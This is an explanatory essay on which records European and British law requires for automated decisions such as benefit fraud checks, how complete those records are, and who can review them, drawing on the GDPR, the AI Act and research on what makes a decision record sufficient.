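A department that expects claimants to use its records against it has a reason to keep few of them, so what it keeps depends largely on what the law requires. Two European laws matter most. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and Britain kept its own version after leaving the European Union. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has far more detailed record-keeping rules, but most of them don't apply yet. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, the same year the reviewability framework came out. The Act and the framework overlap, but this isn't evidence that either influenced the other.

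### What data protection law requires

Under the GDPR, an organisation that decides how to use personal data must be able to show that it complies. Article 30 requires the organisation to keep a written record of what it uses the data for, whose data it holds and who receives it. Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any use likely to put people at high risk, which includes many automated decisions. Article 15 lets people obtain their own data, and Article 58 lets regulators demand information, carry out audits and enter premises.

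The Article 30 record is an inventory, so it would show that a benefits department uses earnings data to detect fraud, but not which earnings figure led a particular claimant to lose her advance. The impact assessment is closer to the framework's commissioning records, though the GDPR does not require anyone to publish it. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 31% of respondents said their organisations kept records to comply with laws and regulations, often naming data protection law, while 74% said they kept them to monitor or improve the system's performance. The law therefore seems to add to records that organisations keep mostly for their own reasons.

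Article 15 also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice explained this phrase in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, nor would a detailed description of every step. An explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. If the credit agency claims that the information is a trade secret, the agency must show it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

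The ruling matches the group's test that recipients should be able to understand the information they are given. It also makes records more useful, because an agency that has since replaced its model would struggle to explain what it "actually applied" unless it had recorded the version and inputs at the time. But the right covers only decisions made without real human involvement. In the earlier *SCHUFA* case (2023), the court held that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A claimant whose file an official had properly reviewed would probably still not have this right.

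British courts may consider the 2025 ruling but don't have to follow it, and British law has since moved away from the EU's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, lets organisations make significant decisions entirely by machine in many more situations than before. But they must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, contest the outcome and have a person intervene. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

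These safeguards apply only if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. In the Universal Credit example, whether a claimant has these rights could therefore depend on a log showing that officials closed most files within seconds, but the Act does not specifically require such a log. It also confirms that an organisation answering a request for personal data need only make a reasonable and proportionate search, so a department with badly organised records might be able to hand over less than one with well-organised records.

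### What the AI Act will add

The AI Act's strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, including many that decide who gets public benefits, score people's credit or screen job applicants. The company that develops such a system (the provider) must write technical documentation covering the main design choices and the reasons for them, where the data came from and the test results. The system must log events automatically. The organisation that uses it (the deployer) must keep any logs it controls. Public bodies and some private firms must also assess how their use of the system could affect people's fundamental rights.

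These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It did so mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

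A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until someone significantly changes its design. The European Union has clarified that one unit is enough to qualify, so a supplier that sells a single copy in November 2027 can keep selling the same design under the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Until then, a benefits office in an EU country could keep using an unchanged fraud model without the logs the Act requires.

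| Stage | GDPR, already in force | AI Act, for high-risk systems from December 2027 or later | What remains thin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Purposes of using the data; impact assessment for risky uses | Risk management file; assessment of effects on fundamental rights by some deployers | Why the organisation wanted the system, and which alternatives it rejected |
| Model building | General duty to demonstrate compliance | Design choices, data sources, test reports | Models outside the high-risk list |
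| Decision-making | Access to personal data; explanation of some fully automated decisions | Automatic logs; explanation of the system's role in a decision | What staff did with the output, and what happened to the person afterwards |
| Investigation | Regulators' powers to demand information and audit | Authorities' access to documents and logs | Access for charities, journalists and the people affected |

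The Act covers model building best and is looser about logging. According to the text quoted in *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a guide by the law firm Mishcon, logs must help identify risks and major modifications, help the provider monitor its product after sale, and help the deployer monitor the system in use. The listed purposes do not include helping someone challenge a decision. The Act specifies what logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, and even then it requires the input data only for searches that led to a match. Those records would not have been enough in *Bridges*, where the court needed data about the people who had triggered no alert.

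A log of the system's inputs and outputs may also omit the human part of the decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that many serious failures come from confusion over who is responsible, or from staff who delegate too much and don't exercise oversight. The paper proposes a minimum record of how people and the system work together.

The retention periods also differ. Bauer Group's *Record-Keeping*, a set of company compliance notes, reports that providers must keep technical documentation for ten years, but deployers need to keep logs for only six months. A claimant who learns of a mistake after a year might find a full description of how the system was supposed to work but no log of what it did in her case.

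The Act does cover part of the supply chain. A provider must agree in writing with its component suppliers on the information and technical access it needs from them. The European Union's 2026 amendment lets authorities fine companies that break this rule. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. In the traffic accident example, the carmaker could use a rule of this kind to get test results from the company that made its vision model. The rule would not connect the carmaker with the mapping service, which is not one of its suppliers.

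Article 86 gives the person affected one new right. She can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in a significant decision about her and the main elements of that decision, even if an official made it. The 2026 amendment didn't postpone this article, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't start to apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful that anyone can rely on the right before then.

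### What the record of one decision should contain

Even a department that kept records at all four stages might be unable to say why it refused a particular claimant. Brandes (2026) argues in *Record Sufficiency* that reviewability leaves this problem open, because it offers a method for choosing what to record at each stage but leaves the format of the records to later work. Brandes calls the record of a decision sufficient if it is true and if a reader, using only the record and the items it cites, can explain the decision, see the limits of what it means, work through it again (or see why that is impossible), and challenge it.

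Brandes derives ten questions from these four uses. A question belongs on the list if a record that answered only the other nine would fail at one of the uses. Brandes's examples concern decisions about objects, such as whether a company may publish an image, but the questions also fit the benefits case.

| Question | Possible answer for a refused advance |
|---|---|
| What did someone assert, and who? | The fraud team: this claim is too doubtful to pay in advance |
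| Why was the matter not already settled? | The risk score was high, but the claimant's payslips looked genuine |
| What material did the decision rest on? | The score, the model version, the tax agency's earnings figure, the payslips |
| Who or what decided? | A named review officer |
| Which rule applied, and how? | The rule on unexplained earnings; the two figures did not match |
| What was the result, and how far does it extend? | No advance on this claim |
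| What does the result not establish? | That the claimant committed fraud |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | The tax agency's figure is correct |
| Can someone repeat the decision? | The score, yes; the officer's judgement, no |
| Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | The appeals team, with proof of the correct earnings |

Organisations rarely record the answers to the seventh and eighth questions, though both could matter a lot here. A housing office that saw only the word "refused" might think the claimant had committed fraud. If her employer later admitted entering a month's pay twice, and this was recorded, anyone reading the record would know that the refusal no longer had a basis.

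Brandes also tested how much of this a program can check. He wrote three artificial records and made 164 faulty versions of them, each with one defect. A basic format check rejected the 51 versions that lacked a required section and accepted the other 113. It also accepted a record in which the claim, the rule, the limits and the route of challenge were all blank. Brandes's additional checks caught the remaining defects, which he had designed them to catch.

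Two further records passed every check. In one, Brandes had rewritten the dissenting opinions as agreement. A reader could have caught this lie only by using a source outside the record, because a false record can look exactly like a true one. The other record truthfully described a decision in which a system had misapplied its own rule, and a careful reader could find that mistake by applying the rule to the evidence.

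Legally required records can still lack basic information. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they remove or restrict content, and to send a version of those reasons to a public database. Brandes examined 25 entries from 25 platforms. In 18 of them, no free-text field explained why the item had broken the rule, although the form has a field for that explanation. One platform had entered the French word for "empty" in the compulsory field for the facts. According to another entry, staff had copied one date from another field so that the form would upload.

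The sample is small and nearly all from a single day, and a language model did the coding, which Brandes then checked. The users affected may also have received fuller statements than the public database shows. Brandes did not test whether people given a sufficient record understand or challenge decisions better. Still, from these entries it is easy to imagine a busy benefits department filling in ten compulsory boxes carelessly.

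### Who writes the records

Records can be empty because staff were rushed, or misleading because staff feared liability. Suppose a manager learns that the fraud model flags disabled claimants unusually often. Writing this down would help the department fix the problem, but it would also create evidence for any claimant who sues, so she may prefer to raise it by telephone. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 16% of respondents said their organisations had to record things they would rather not, and the same share had found problems in their records, such as missing details and inconsistencies. The researchers list ways staff can appear compliant while undermining the records, including choosing a favourable category for an event and avoiding any activity that the system records.

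They use the term "accountability capture" for the way organisations rearrange work so that they can record it, and for the effects that follow. In one of their examples, employers began measuring office attendance by counting badge swipes, and some employees swiped in, stayed briefly and went home. Amazon responded by counting only visits of at least two hours. Similarly, if auditors check how long officials in the benefits office keep a file open, officials may leave files open without reading them.

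Cobbe and colleagues also warn that incomplete records may mislead a reviewer about where the fault lies. If the department kept thorough test results for its model but no minutes of the meeting that lowered the threshold, a reviewer would probably spend her time on the model. Cobbe and colleagues add that organisations need ways to verify that records are genuine and accurate, but leave those methods to future research.

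Technical seals can show that someone altered a log after the event, but not that the original entry was true. Brandes therefore recommends comparing a record with others that the decision-maker did not write. The investigator in the traffic accident example did this with the lighting contractor's log. A benefits department controls most of its own records, so a reviewer would need to get a second version from the tax agency, the software supplier or the claimant.

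The law can also make a missing record worse for a manufacturer than an embarrassing one. Under a revised EU directive on defective products, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a court must presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The directive's preamble extends the presumption to products without the logging equipment that the law requires. A manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption, but it has much less reason to withhold evidence. These rules cover injuries and damaged property, so they might help the pedestrian in the accident but not the claimant who lost her advance. The Commission had proposed similar presumptions for other harms caused by AI, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

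### Who examines the records, and what they can do about them

Under the AI Act, providers of most systems on the list of sensitive uses check their own compliance. According to the European Union, outside assessors currently have a role only for the biometric systems on that list. For the other systems, possibly nobody outside the company will read the documentation unless an authority asks for it. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can obtain documents they need through the authority that supervises the market.

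More compulsory audits would not necessarily solve this. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) examined the audit provisions in the Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act, and asked who would carry out the audits. They expect the large, traditional audit firms to gain much of the influence, and think these firms' standard procedures, subcontracting and tight timetables could displace the more searching methods that researchers have developed. Under the Digital Services Act, the audited company also chooses and pays its auditor, although the auditor may not sell the company related services for a year before and after the audit.

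This is a problem for reviewability because the framework leaves each organisation to anticipate what its reviewers will need. If the likely reviewer is a firm with a standard checklist, the organisation has a strong incentive to produce records that fit it. A welfare charity might ask why the department lowered its threshold just before the end of the financial year, but it has no right to audit the department.

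Cobbe and colleagues accept that records are not a complete answer. Even a reviewable system, they say, may reveal little about an organisation's business model, or about how automation shifts power between the organisation and the people it makes decisions about. Reviewers can also interpret the same records differently. Cobbe and colleagues add that transparency achieves little without substantive means of accountability and control. For example, complete records might show that ministers had set a low threshold to save money, knowing that it would delay payments to thousands of honest claimants. If that choice was lawful, a judge could not overturn it, and the claimants would have to persuade Parliament or the voters to change it.
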